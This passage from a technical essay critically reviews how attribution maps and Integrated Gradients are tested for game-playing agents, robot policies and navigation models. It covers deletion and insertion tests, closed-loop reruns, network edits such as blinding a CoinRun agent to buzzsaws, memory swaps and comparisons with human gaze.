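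The cause was the method's score, which adds up the squared changes in every action's value. If blurring a patch changes the internal features by a vector d, the action values change by Wd, where W is the output layer, and the score is the squared length of Wd. For random weights, this is on average proportional to the squared length of d. A patch that strongly disturbs the features therefore tends to score highly with almost any output layer. When Huber and colleagues measured only the chosen action's value, the maps became far more dependent on the weights. Blacking out patches instead of blurring them made little difference.

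Their insertion tests gave less encouraging results. They tried 4,918 combinations of settings to find ones that did well on insertion, but no method did well across all versions of the test. When the test used random filling and took the chosen action's advantage as the output, random scores beat every method in the main comparison on Frostbite and Space Invaders. Two of the methods beat random scores after the researchers switched from black patches to grey or blurred ones.

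In *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020) argue that the conclusion of Adebayo and colleagues does not apply to game-playing agents. They compared plain gradients, guided backpropagation and four variants of Grad-CAM on Breakout and Seaquest, but did not test Integrated Gradients. They preferred guided backpropagation, one of the methods that had failed the weight randomisation test.

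Rosynski and colleagues' best evidence comes from debugging. One Seaquest agent scored over 3,000 points, which didn't suggest a fault, but its value maps looked chaotic, and this led them to two programming errors in the part of the network that estimates value. The maps evidently carried some information about the network. But they judged the maps by eye and didn't randomise any weights, so they haven't shown that guided backpropagation would pass the weight-randomisation test it failed. They also found no sign that the Grad-CAM maps highlighted the objects behind a particular action, such as a fish the agent was swimming away from.

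Chen and colleagues did include Integrated Gradients. They treated each object's scores as a vote for the action they favoured most, and counted how often the winning action matched the agent's real action. The table shows the results when votes from nearer objects count for more.

| Game | Blanking one feature at a time | Integrated Gradients | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, two frames of grids | 68% | 29% | 27% |
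| Pac-Man, images | 32% | 15% | 17% |
| Space Invaders | 31% | 21% | 29% |
| Breakout | 33% | 27% | 28% |

The grid version of Pac-Man has four actions, so random guessing would match 25% of the time. Integrated Gradients barely beats that.

The voting rule is partly responsible for this apparently poor result. If we instead summed each action's scores over all inputs and added its baseline output, we would get the action's real output, by completeness. The agent always chooses the action with the largest output, so agreement would be 100%, apart from numerical error.

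The vote does worse because it ignores the size of each score and, in Pac-Man, counts only the food, not the ghosts. Perfect agreement from adding the scores would also prove little, because any complete method would produce it, however it divided the total. The experiment does show that an Integrated Gradients score on a single piece of food is a poor predictor of where Pac-Man will go.

In *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, Zuo, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a second network, VisionMask, to draw the map. It learns masks that keep the agent's action the same when only the highlighted region is visible, and leave the agent undecided when that region is hidden. They compared it with four covering and blurring methods on Super Mario Bros and three Atari games, but did not compare it with Integrated Gradients.

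| Game | Deletion: VisionMask, best rival (lower is better) | Insertion: VisionMask, best rival (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Super Mario Bros | 0.171, 0.189 | 0.422, 0.380 |
| Enduro | 0.349, 0.333 | 0.402, 0.391 |
| Seaquest | 0.065, 0.076 | 0.343, 0.290 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.196, 0.188 | 0.628, 0.458 |

Zuo and colleagues write that VisionMask outperforms the other methods in every game, but SARFA, which isolates the chosen action, did slightly better on Enduro and Ms. Pac-Man in the full deletion test. The insertion results are stronger, but VisionMask's training closely resembles an insertion test, because it has to preserve the action while part of the image is hidden, and the other methods had no such training.

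### One frame or many, one action or a whole drive

When a policy has memory, a deletion test must also specify which frames to edit. Hiding a rival car only in the newest frame leaves it in the memory or the older frames. In the leaky memory described earlier, which keeps 90% of its value at each step, the newest of many identical frames supplies 10% of the output and the newest ten supply 65%. Testing one frame could therefore make the rival seem unimportant. If the policy takes a stack of four frames, removing the rival from only the newest may also make the policy respond as if the car had suddenly vanished.

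Hiding the same pixels in every frame avoids the sudden disappearance. But if the car moves across the image, those pixels show the car in one frame and the road in another, so a mask for a moving object has to follow it.

The tester also has to choose between an open-loop and a closed-loop test. In an open-loop test, the policy acts on the original images, and the tester uses the altered images only to compute what the policy would have done at each step. In a closed-loop test, the policy acts on the altered images, so each error changes what it sees next. *GRAF-VLA* (2026) describes both tests for robots. Its open-loop test measures the distance between the movements planned with and without the masked parts of the image, and its closed-loop test measures how often the robot completes its task.

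These tests can rank the same two regions in opposite orders. For example, a steady side wind might push a car 1 cm to the right at every step. The policy steers back by a fifth of the car's distance from the centre line, so the car settles 5 cm off centre, where the correction cancels the push. Hiding region A stops the correction, while hiding region B keeps it but adds an error of 2 cm to the right at every step.

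| | Steering change per step, open loop | Distance off centre after 100 steps, closed loop |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing hidden | 0 cm | 5 cm |
| Region A hidden | 1 cm | 105 cm |
| Region B hidden | 2 cm | 15 cm |

Removing region B changes each command twice as much as removing region A, but the policy corrects most of the resulting drift. Without region A it can't correct at all, and small errors accumulate. An Integrated Gradients map of steering explains one command at a time, so the open-loop test is the fairer check of its faithfulness. The closed-loop test shows what the policy needs to keep the car on the road.

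Robots show the same gap. In *Let It Be Simple* (2026), a policy without readings of its arm's position followed recorded demonstrations about as accurately as the full policy, with errors 0.93 to 1.03 times as large, but it often failed when it controlled the arm. When the researchers restarted its failed attempts from just before the grasp, the full policy succeeded in 94.4% of them and the policy without readings succeeded in 5.6%.

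*Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (2026) reports that, among 16 robot policies of one type, those that looked most robust in open-loop tests to errors in their readings tended to succeed least often in closed loop, even with perfect readings. The rank correlation was 0.93.

Closed-loop results are noisier because a whole run may yield only a success or a failure. *GRAF-VLA* uses ten runs per task at each level of masking. If the true success rate is 50%, the standard error for one task is about 16 percentage points, so small differences mean little unless they are averaged over many tasks.

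Helmboldt (2022), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, ran closed-loop deletion on a weak Breakout agent (average score 38) and a strong one (380). As in the black-pixel test on the solo racing agent, Helmboldt blacked out the pixels with the highest saliency at every step while the agent played, and recorded how many it took to reduce the agent's score to 5% of normal. The thesis describes Integrated Gradients but doesn't test it.

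| Method | Pixels removed, weak agent | Pixels removed, strong agent |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Plain gradient | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| RISE (random masks) | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| Grad-CAM | More than 10% | 2.7% |
| SmoothGrad | More than 10% | More than 10% |

Layer-wise relevance propagation did best because deleting the pixels it marked reliably erased the ball. But any player would lose without seeing the ball, so a map that marks it scores well whatever else the agent relies on. SmoothGrad mostly marked the empty background, which is already black, so deleting it changed nothing. Each result also comes from a single game, and the weak agent sometimes doubled its usual score with pixels missing.

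The RISE result is more surprising because removing a patch of bricks made the score collapse even though the ball and paddle stayed visible. Helmboldt concludes that the agents use those bricks as reference points. Alternatively, the unfamiliar hole in the wall may have disrupted the agents' play. Removing an equally large patch of other bricks would help to distinguish these explanations.

*See like a Robot* (2026) includes this kind of control. Hiding the robot and the target object in the policy's map of 3D positions lowered its success rate. The policy still succeeded 51.5% of the time when the same mask covered an irrelevant place, and 52.5% of the time when the mask was replaced by an equal number of scattered hidden pixels. The drop therefore came from what the mask covered and not simply from its size.

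*LIBERO-VPro* (2026) reports that corrupting a robot's images did relatively little harm during the grasp and more while the robot was reaching for or carrying the object. A single deletion score for a whole run averages over these phases.

### Rerunning the robot after every change

In *IMPACT-VLA*, Kim and Park (2026) built an attribution method based on closed-loop reruns. They studied a robot policy on 30 simulated tasks. The policy receives images from a fixed camera and a wrist camera, arm position readings, and a written instruction.

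For each task, they split one successful run into phases, usually four or five, at the points where the robot's movements changed markedly. A block is one input during one phase, such as the wrist camera during the approach. To remove a camera's block, they reran the task from the same starting point and replaced that camera's images during the phase with an average image, computed from runs of all ten tasks in the same group. Every later image came from the new run, so the robot saw the consequences of its altered movements.

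They scored the blocks with the Shapley rule, using task success as the output and averaging over 128 random orders of restoring the blocks. In 25 of the 30 tasks, the most important input changed at least once between neighbouring phases.

The ranking was tested by removing or restoring the top one to five blocks in new closed-loop runs. In this table, the deletion score is the success lost, so higher is better in both columns.

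| Ranking method | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley scores from reruns | 0.810 | 0.104 |
| Removing one block at a time, in closed loop | 0.780 | 0.017 |
| Change in the immediate action | 0.670 | 0.030 |
| Random | 0.278 | 0.005 |

Kim and Park conclude that reruns more faithfully identify the information a task requires than immediate changes in action do. Their data support this, but the comparison favours reruns because the rerun ranking and the test both measure task success. A ranking by immediate changes in action could still explain that action better. The low insertion scores show that a few blocks alone rarely let the robot finish the task. Kim and Park did not test Integrated Gradients.

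The reruns also showed that later information can make up for earlier losses. Kim and Park studied pairs of blocks from different phases that seemed to duplicate each other. Removing the earlier block raised the later one's average contribution to success from 0.025 to 0.082. The robot often succeeded without returning to its original path, so a large change in movement didn't always mean that it had lost information it needed.

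Their method would need too many runs to map individual pixels. Five phases and four inputs make 20 blocks, so 128 orders take 128 × 21 = 2,688 runs for each task. The racing agent's image has 4,096 pixels, so even treating each pixel as one block for the whole race would require more than 500,000 races. An Integrated Gradients map could instead narrow the choice to a few regions, such as the car ahead, the kerb and the treeline. Researchers could then hide each region during one phase of a corner, rerun the race, and compare the result with that of hiding a region of the same size elsewhere.

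## Changing the scene or the network

Hiding part of an image can show that a policy depends on that part, but not what information the policy takes from it. If a map is bright on the car ahead, the racing agent may be judging the gap, or it may be following that car's line through the bend. The agent would steer differently in each case if the car ahead drifted wide, so we can test which explanation is right by moving that car. We can also leave the scene unchanged and disable the part of the network that seems to detect cars.

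### Forty-six claims about game-playing agents

Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers for claims about game-playing agents that used maps as evidence, and found 46 in 11 of the papers. In all 46, researchers took bright areas to be the agent's focus, and in 40 they also explained its behaviour. Only 3 of the claims came with a further experiment.

One of those three was that an agent had memorised its route through Ms. Pac-Man. The researchers put an extra pellet beside a path the agent had followed in training, and the agent went past without eating it. One of the untested claims was that a Seaquest agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy. Atrey and colleagues object that it is unclear what could refute this claim, but a change of scene might. If we replace the diver with an enemy and the agent responds differently, it can tell the two apart.

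They recommend that each claim state which objects are bright, what the agent has learned about them that makes them bright, and how it will therefore behave. In Breakout, for example, players often knock a tunnel through the wall of bricks so that the ball bounces around above it. A claim about this would be that the bricks are bright because the agent has learned to recognise a half-finished tunnel, and that it will therefore steer the ball there.

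To test such claims, Atrey and colleagues used ToyBox, a remake of Atari games that lets researchers set the position of every object. The game draws the edited scene itself, so the picture has no smudges or holes. But an edit can still change too much. For instance, moving the player also changes its distance from every enemy.

Their agents had no memory. They made three kinds of map, using plain gradients, blurred patches and hidden objects, but didn't test Integrated Gradients.

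### Moving bricks, scores and enemies

In Breakout, the tunnel was bright in the map. When the researchers shifted the whole wall sideways, the tunnel was dimmer on the left of the screen and brighter on the right. The paddle was on the right, so they also moved the ball and paddle to the left, but the mirrored scene didn't produce a mirrored map. The brightness evidently depended on where the tunnel was.

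This result counts against the claim that the agent aims at tunnels in general. The map may still be faithful, because the network may respond to tunnels only in places where they often appeared during training, and a faithful map would then be dimmer elsewhere. The experiment measured only the map's brightness and didn't check where the agent sent the ball, which is the behaviour the claim describes.

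The second experiment used Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, in which the displayed score was often as bright as the player in the maps. The agent may have used the score to keep its place in a memorised route, so the researchers tested this by freezing the score, counting it down from 3,000, resetting it to zero every few steps, or replacing it with random numbers. They followed each version for 1,000 steps.

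The changes hurt the agent's play to different degrees, but the brightness of the score hardly changed. Across the four changes and three kinds of map, the correlation between the change in brightness and the change in reward ranged from −0.10 to 0.29, so brightness accounted for at most about 8% of the variation in reward. Even that may be too high. When an agent died early, the researchers set its brightness to zero and carried its last reward forward, which could create a correlation by itself.

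Atrey and colleagues conclude that the maps are not enough to determine the agent's behaviour. I would give the maps some credit. They were bright at the score, which a person playing Amidar has little reason to watch, and altering the score did change how the agent played. The maps correctly showed that the agent depended on the score, but nobody could have used them to predict which alterations would do the most harm.

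The third experiment tested the impression that enemies near the player were brighter. Across 1,000 frames of ordinary play, distance and brightness on the blurring maps were weakly correlated, with values from −0.19 to −0.32 for the five enemies. When the researchers moved the enemies closer or farther away themselves, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13, and only one was clearly different from zero. Most of the original pattern must have had another cause, such as the parts of the maze where enemies and player tend to meet.

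"Exploratory Not Explanatory" recommends using saliency maps to suggest hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses with experiments. Its measurements don't cover Integrated Gradients, but the advice applies to it too. Even a perfectly accurate attribution for the score display in Amidar would be one number for one frame, and it wouldn't show how the agent responds when the display counts backwards.

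### Blinding an agent to buzzsaws

In 2020, researchers tested their Integrated Gradients maps for the platform game CoinRun by editing the network. The agent runs and jumps past enemies, lava and circular saws to reach a coin at the far end of a randomly generated level. Only the coin gives a reward, so the value estimate is roughly the probability of finishing the level, with a small discount for delay.

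The network had five convolutional layers and saw one 64 by 64 image at a time. The researchers chose a network without memory so that they wouldn't have to display maps of several frames at once. To provide some of the missing information, the game showed the agent's velocity as two grey squares in a corner of the image. But some failures still came from the lack of memory. In one, the agent jumped into a buzzsaw that a moving enemy had briefly hidden.

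Instead of attributing the value estimate to pixels, they attributed it to the activations of the third convolutional layer, where they found detectors for objects. If A(x) stands for these activations and F for the rest of the network, the value estimate is V(x) = F(A(x)). The scores are

IG(x) = A(x) × ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA(x)) dα

where the multiplication is separate for each activation. The baseline sets every activation to zero, and the scores sum to V(x) − F(0). The researchers used ten steps. This version never feeds the network a dimmed image, and a black pixel no longer scores zero automatically. But an activation of zero does, and the later layers may find scaled-down activations just as unfamiliar as the early layers find dimmed images.

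The layer has 32 channels, each responding to a learned pattern, so every location gets 32 scores. To group the channels, the researchers collected scores from a few thousand frames in a table M, with a row for each location and a column for each channel. They looked for two smaller tables, W and H, with no negative entries, such that M ≈ WH. Each row of H is a fixed mixture of channels, and W gives the amount of each mixture at each location. Because this method can't handle negative numbers, they put the absolute values of the negative scores in separate rows.

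Most mixtures were close to a single channel. The researchers looked at the image patches that most activated each mixture and identified mixtures for buzzsaws, coins and enemies moving left, among others.

They then tried to remove a mixture from the network. If v is its direction among the 32 channels, multiplying the activations by

P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖²

removes the part that lies along v and keeps the rest. With three channels and v = (1, 0, 0), for example, the activations (5, 2, 7) become (0, 2, 7). The researchers built this multiplication into the weights of the next layer and ran each edited agent on 10,000 levels. The table shows the percentage of levels that ended in each kind of failure.

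| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Blinding the agent to buzzsaws made it 34 times as likely to die on one, while its other failures hardly changed. The second edit was almost as specific, but it also increased failures caused by enemies moving right, perhaps because enemies can turn around.

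The last row shows that the buzzsaw edit was incomplete. Making buzzsaws invisible raised the failure rate by 31.8 percentage points, while the edit raised it by 12.4, or 39% as much. Repeating the edit increased that share to about 50% at best before the agent's other abilities suffered. The network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the researchers' grouped maps had not revealed.

This is strong evidence that the researchers had labelled the detector correctly, since they predicted which deaths would increase. It is weaker evidence for Integrated Gradients, because the edit doesn't test the scores in any particular frame and a simpler method might have found the same detector. Factorising the raw activations also gave mixtures close to single channels.

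The maps also explained the value estimate, while the deaths depended on the agent's actions. The test worked because the value and action outputs used the same convolutional layers. The Gran Turismo agent has a separate critic network, so blinding the critic to other cars would not change how the trained agent drives.

### Odd signs and strange frames

In the CoinRun maps, coins usually raised the value estimate and enemies usually lowered it. In one frame, though, the buzzsaw detector scored positively at one location and negatively at the next. The researchers' best guess is that credit was split oddly between correlated features. For example, every level ends with both a coin and a long wall. If the value estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when they come into view, one network could add 1 for each, while another could add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both networks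 would give the same estimate on every level, but the wall would be positive in one network's maps and negative in the other's.

The maps were strangest in frames where the value estimate jumped. At one point the network misidentified the crouching agent as a buzzsaw, and its estimate fell from 94% to 85%. Most features then had large positive or negative scores, and much of the total lay outside the mixtures the researchers had found. They have no good explanation for this, although these are the frames an engineer would most want to understand.

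Changing the scene can separate the coin from the wall. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained other agents on a version of CoinRun where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents mostly ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the basic result and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could cope with coins in any position.

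Langosco and colleagues also found that the actor and the critic had learned different stand-ins for the coin, even though they trained together. A value map that was bright on the coin would therefore be poor evidence that the agent was heading for it.

In another of their experiments, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. A map that highlighted the line couldn't have shown whether the agent was responding to its colour or its shape, because the same pixels carry both. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, the agent went for the gem 89% of the time.

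### Readable features and varied training

The researchers who made the buzzsaw edit suspected they could interpret their agent's features only because its training levels were so varied. To check, they trained agents on fixed sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, two agents for each size. Two of the researchers then judged how consistently each of eight features picked out the same kind of object and whether its scores made sense. The table shows averages over agents and judges.

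| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

With only 100 training levels, the agent's value estimate rose smoothly through each level, and the maps highlighted irrelevant background objects. The agent had apparently memorised how long each level took.

The judging was rough. For one of the 100-level agents, one judge found 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other found 8.75%. The judges could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on, and they stopped once the trend looked clear. Asking whether scores made sense also favours plausible maps over faithful ones. The researchers call their hypothesis highly unproven.

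If it is right, the racing agent's features for cars might be easier to read than its features for scenery. The agent trains and races on the same track, so the trees never move, while the other cars are in different places in every race. A bright treeline would then be harder to interpret than a bright car.

### Giving a policy a different past

We can extend the same tests to memory. Suppose a rival came up on the racing agent's left and is now alongside, out of view. The map is bright on the rival in frames from a second ago. To find out what the agent remembers, we can change those frames, recompute the recurrent state from them, and keep the last frame and all the sensor readings the same.

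| What the agent remembers | Rival removed from earlier frames | Rival shown on the right instead | Rival shown approaching more slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that a car is near | Steering changes | No change | No change |
| Which side the car is on | Steering changes | Steers the other way | No change |
| Its side and its speed | Steering changes | Steers the other way | Steering changes |

All three explanations predict that the rival will be bright on the map, but each row of the table is different. The usual test is to remove the rival, but this is the only change that can't distinguish between the explanations.

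Moving the rival in a single frame would make it jump across the road and back. Simulating two complete approaches by the rival that end in the same final frame is better. Atrey and colleagues warn that their method would work poorly if a recurrent agent sees repeated changes, because it may remember the earlier ones. Reloading the same saved state before each test avoids this problem.

Integrated Gradients can use an alternative history as its baseline. Suppose the agent steers 0.2 to the right when the rival came up on the left, and 0.2 to the left when it came up on the right. With the second history as the baseline for the first, the scores of the earlier frames sum to 0.4, and the last frame scores zero because it is the same in both. Completeness guarantees that total, so the scores of individual frames are more informative than their sum. If the scores of frames from about a second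 earlier add up to 0.3, replacing only those frames with their counterparts from the second history should change the steering by roughly 0.3, unless other frames duplicate them or interact with them.

We can also swap the recurrent state between two runs and leave the images unchanged. This is quicker, but it replaces everything the state holds. If one run was approaching a hairpin and the other was on a straight, the steering will change regardless of what the agent remembers about its rivals. The two runs should therefore match in everything except the memory under test. As a check, we can put a run's own state back, which should change nothing.

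### Swapping memories in robots

Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026), in *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*, ran almost exactly this experiment on robot policies. In one task, a robot takes a block from a tray and must later return it to the same tray. The researchers created pairs of histories in which the block came from different trays but the final camera images, arm positions and instructions were identical. The policy could then identify the right tray only from its stored earlier observations.

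Swapping the stores changed the robot's action in all 64 pairs. The robot moved towards the correct tray 73% of the time, but it chose correctly for both histories under all three random seeds in only 20 pairs. Choosing at random would achieve this in about one pair out of 64, so the memory clearly helped. Most of the errors involved one location, where the robot was correct only 11.5% of the time.

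In a second task, the robot had to swap two blocks between three trays. Exchanging memories changed the action in all 24 pairs, but the robot headed for the same tray whichever memory it had. An accurate map of this policy could show bright past frames because they change the movement. A viewer would probably conclude, wrongly, that the robot was using them to choose a tray.

When Zhang and colleagues replaced a robot's history early in the first task, its next movements didn't yet favour either location, but every run later went to the one that matched the replacement history. A map of the action just after the swap could miss this influence, because the memory hadn't yet affected the choice.

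On a physical robot, swapping memories changed the planned joint angles by 0.0076 radians, while changing the random seed changed them by 0.0674 radians. Telling the effect of memory from noise required repeated runs.

In *MemJev*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) swapped a true recurrent state. In their system, a network with recurrent memory takes in the camera images and chooses the next subgoal, and a separate policy without memory moves the arm. They tested it on 16 tasks, including some that require counting repeated movements and some that require copying a pattern from a video.

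| Memory | Success, all tasks | Counting | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 57.3% | 67.0% | 47.5% |
| Swapped with another run of the same task | 36.6% | 42.0% | 31.5% |
| Rebuilt from the last eight frames | 26.8% | 16.0% | 26.0% |
| Not updated after the video | 39.5% | 13.0% | 46.0% |
| Network trained without memory | 38.2% | 41.5% | 35.0% |

Stopping updates once the robot began to act ruined counting but hardly affected imitation. A map of past frames should therefore be bright on frames from the robot's own movements in the counting tasks, and on frames from the video in the imitation tasks.

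Swapping in a memory from another run did less harm than rebuilding the memory from recent frames, probably because Park and colleagues took the replacement from the corresponding point in the other run, so some of its contents were still correct. The last row shows that the trained network depended on its memory more than the task required. Rebuilding the memory made that network 30.5 points worse, but a network trained without memory was only 19.1 points worse.

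*MemBodied* (2026) includes a cruder version of the swap, in which a robot kept its memory from earlier attempts. Average success fell from 50.0% to 36.8%, although success rose on one of the five tasks.

Liao and Cao (2026), in *Present but Not Remembered*, studied robot policies that receive a short history of images. They replaced the network's internal activations for the earlier image with those from another recording and measured how much the action changed. One policy, Octo, picks its actions partly at random, so they also replaced its activations with identical copies and subtracted the change this produced.

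Their measurements suggest that Octo uses the earlier image even when the current one is intact, although they conclude that it does so only when the current one is almost completely lost. At the first layer, the replacement changed the action by 0.356 with the current image intact and by 0.481 with it blacked out, so Octo relied more on the past when the current image was blacked out. A second policy, CronusVLA, relied on the past less in that case.

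Liao and Cao also found that they could predict almost everything in Octo's activations for the earlier image from the current one. An object may therefore be bright in a past-frame map only because it is still in view. Choosing moments when the object is no longer in view avoids this problem.

### Editing part of a memory

*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) tests which parts of a navigation policy's state matter, which swapping the whole state can't show. Starting a policy with a state from a run that had already settled into its solution cut the most common settling time to about 50 steps. Randomising only the parts of that state that correlated with the task brought the time back to about 250 steps, no better than starting without the state.

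In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) edited an agent's memory to make it act in a specific way. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, and its recurrent state keeps a separate set of numbers for each square of the board. They trained simple classifiers to predict from those numbers which way the agent would later push a box off each square. They then changed the state to represent a different plan, which steered the agent's later moves. However, the Sokoban agent receives a symbolic board, and the racing agent's 512 numbers are not grouped by location.

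None of these studies began with an Integrated Gradients map of past frames. Wang and colleagues came closest by making gradient maps of earlier frames and then corrupting or shuffling those frames.

Researchers could look for a direction in the racing agent's recurrent state that tracks whether a hidden car is on the left or the right, and remove it at every step with the projection used in the buzzsaw edit. If the agent then began to turn into cars it could no longer see, but still avoided visible ones and lapped as fast as before when alone, that would be good evidence that it had used its memory to track hidden cars.

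## Comparing maps with human judgement

Most people who look at an attribution map only check whether the bright areas are the things they would have looked at themselves. They don't go on to edit the scene or the network. Some researchers have measured this match by marking the important parts of an image by hand or by tracking people's eyes.

Suppose a robot turns left because of a poster that hung beside most left-hand doors in its training data. A person asked to mark what matters will mark the door. A faithful map highlights the poster, so it won't match the person's marks. A map that highlights doors regardless of what the network does will match them perfectly.

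| | Faithful map | Map that always marks doors | Map that is mostly noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy uses the door | Agrees | Agrees | Disagrees |
| Policy uses the poster | Disagrees | Agrees | Disagrees |

We can therefore use a map's agreement with human judgement to test the map only if we already know what the policy uses, and to test the policy only if we already trust the map.

Readers tend to assume that sensible-looking highlights are meaningful. In one camera view in *TuringPAI*, the Integrated Gradients map for one version of the driving model marked a pedestrian or cyclist that the other version's map barely showed. The researchers suggest that this may be an additional cue for the planned path, but they might well have called the extra highlight noise if it had fallen on a cloud.

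Researchers sometimes accept a map that looks wrong. Greydanus and colleagues trained a Pong agent that won more than 95% of the time. As the ball approached, the map highlighted little except the agent's own paddle. They concluded that the ball and the opponent move so predictably that the agent hardly needs to watch them. But their method blurred only the newest frame, and the agent's recurrent memory may already have held the ball's path.

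### Marked regions at 200 decision points

*What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (Makowski, Gode and colleagues, 2026) compares maps with human markings for four policies that guide a robot through a building. Each policy is an adapted vision-language model, a network trained on images and text together. It receives a written instruction, such as to go down the hall, the current image and a sample of earlier images. It then outputs an action: move forward, turn left, turn right or stop.

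At 200 decision points, the researchers marked the parts of the image that mattered for the next move. They then took the highest-scoring pixels in each map and calculated what percentage fell inside the marked regions.

Integrated Gradients used a path from a corrupted input to the real one, with the average log-probability of the text or symbols the policy had produced as the target output. The rival method gave each image patch an intervention score. The researchers blurred groups of patches, reran the policy, and measured how far the planned path shifted in position and heading. A patch's score is the average shift over the runs in which it was blurred.

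| Policy | Top 1% of pixels: IG, intervention | Top 10%: IG, intervention | Top 50%: IG, intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| CorrectNav | 52%, 66% | 46%, 52% | 37%, 36% |
| AwareVLN | 46%, 60% | 43%, 55% | 38%, 40% |
| DualVLN | 42%, 55% | 42%, 49% | 40%, 39% |
| NaVILA | 47%, 48% | 44%, 42% | 37%, 34% |

At the top 1%, the intervention score was 13 or 14 points ahead of Integrated Gradients for three of the policies and level with it for NaVILA. At the top 50%, the two were nearly level, with Integrated Gradients slightly ahead for three of the four policies.

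Some of this narrowing is arithmetic. If we kept adding pixels until they covered the whole image, both methods would score the share of the image that the researchers had marked. A random map would get that score at every level, which makes it the natural baseline, but the results don't include it. That score must be at least about 20%, because 40% of the top half of an image is a fifth of the whole. If it were 35%, DualVLN's 42% for Integrated Gradients would be only a little better than chance.

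Makowski and colleagues suggest that the maps are diffuse because gradients propagate poorly from the output back through such a long network to the pixels. Shrinking gradients may be part of the explanation, but they aren't enough by themselves. If every gradient shrank by the same factor, the ranking of the pixels would stay the same, and only the ranking affects these percentages. Completeness also holds however many layers the network has, so the scores should still add up to the change in log-probability. A large completeness gap would support the idea that the calculation had gone wrong, while a small one would make it more likely that the policy's confidence does depend on much of the image.

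The two methods also explain different outputs. Suppose a stretch of wall raises the probability of "forward" from 70% to 95%. The log-probability rises by 0.31, so Integrated Gradients can give the wall a substantial score. If the policy always takes its most probable action, it moves forward with or without the wall, so the intervention score is zero. Integrated Gradients maps could be more diffuse because more of the image affects the policy's confidence than affects its path.

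The marked regions may instead measure plausibility, in which case the intervention score's advantage is that its maps look more like what a person expects. The score has a separate claim to faithfulness because it records changes that happened when the researchers blurred part of the image, but the marked regions don't test that claim.

Makowski and colleagues use the same percentages to judge both the methods and the policies. When Integrated Gradients agrees less with the markings than the other method does, they suspect that the gradients are at fault. When both methods reach only about 40% to 60% agreement, they conclude that the policies are about as sensitive to things a person would call irrelevant as to relevant ones, perhaps because of spurious patterns in training. Each conclusion is reasonable alone, but the first assumes that the policies mostly use the marked regions, which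 conflicts with the second's assumption that they often don't.

Markings can also be too narrow. The researchers ran a similar test on the written instructions. They deleted up to five words at a time and compared the most influential words with a marked phrase. In many cases with low agreement, the policy was responding to related words outside the phrase. Similarly, a policy may use the far end of a hallway when the annotator marked only the near end.

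A third method, which maps individual output words, picked out objects well for words such as "stairs" and "door" but gave diffuse maps for "move forward". Most viewers would like a crisp map of a door for the word "door", but it explains how the model names things rather than how it chooses the robot's next move.

### What the navigation policies remember

Marking past images is harder than marking the current one because the annotator has to guess what the policy still remembers. Makowski and colleagues didn't have past images marked and tested memory only with the intervention score. They blurred a growing share of the stored images, starting with the oldest and moving towards the newest, while each policy followed the correct route.

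For CorrectNav and DualVLN, blurring mattered more as the route went on and as the blur reached more images, which suggests that both draw on their whole visual history. DualVLN became sensitive earlier in the route. This increase was smaller for AwareVLN and NaVILA, which seemed to rely more on recent images. NaVILA was also unusually sensitive in its first few steps. The researchers think AwareVLN was less sensitive than NaVILA because it writes out its reasoning about its progress, which gives it a second record of where it has been.

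They then let the policies act on the blurred memories.

| Policy | Success, no blurring | Oldest 50% blurred | Oldest 90% blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| CorrectNav | 56.0% | 50.0% | 35.8% |
| DualVLN | 48.5% | 44.0% | 21.6% |
| AwareVLN | 58.2% | 49.3% | 15.7% |
| NaVILA | 50.0% | 48.5% | 14.2% |

AwareVLN's actions changed less than NaVILA's when the policies followed a fixed route, but its success rate fell more when the policies' own actions determined the route (43 points against 36). As with the robots in earlier closed-loop tests, the size of the immediate change poorly predicted how much a policy depended on the information. The success rates are also noisy, as DualVLN's rose by 8 points when the blurred share went from 30% to 40%.

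### Human gaze in Atari games

Most studies of game-playing agents judge maps by eye, for a single agent in a few situations, as *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out. In *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) instead compared maps from six Atari games with the gaze of expert players.

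The players had moved through the games almost frame by frame, so they had time to look at whatever they needed. Guo and colleagues trained a network on the eye-tracking data to predict where an expert would look, so they could make comparisons in situations that only the agents reached. On data it hadn't seen, the network's predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with real gaze.

For the agents, the study used the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues. It left out gradient-based maps on the grounds that they can be hard to interpret and may highlight regions without relevant objects. This favours plausible-looking maps before the comparison starts. A method would be at a disadvantage if it correctly showed an agent responding to an empty patch of screen.

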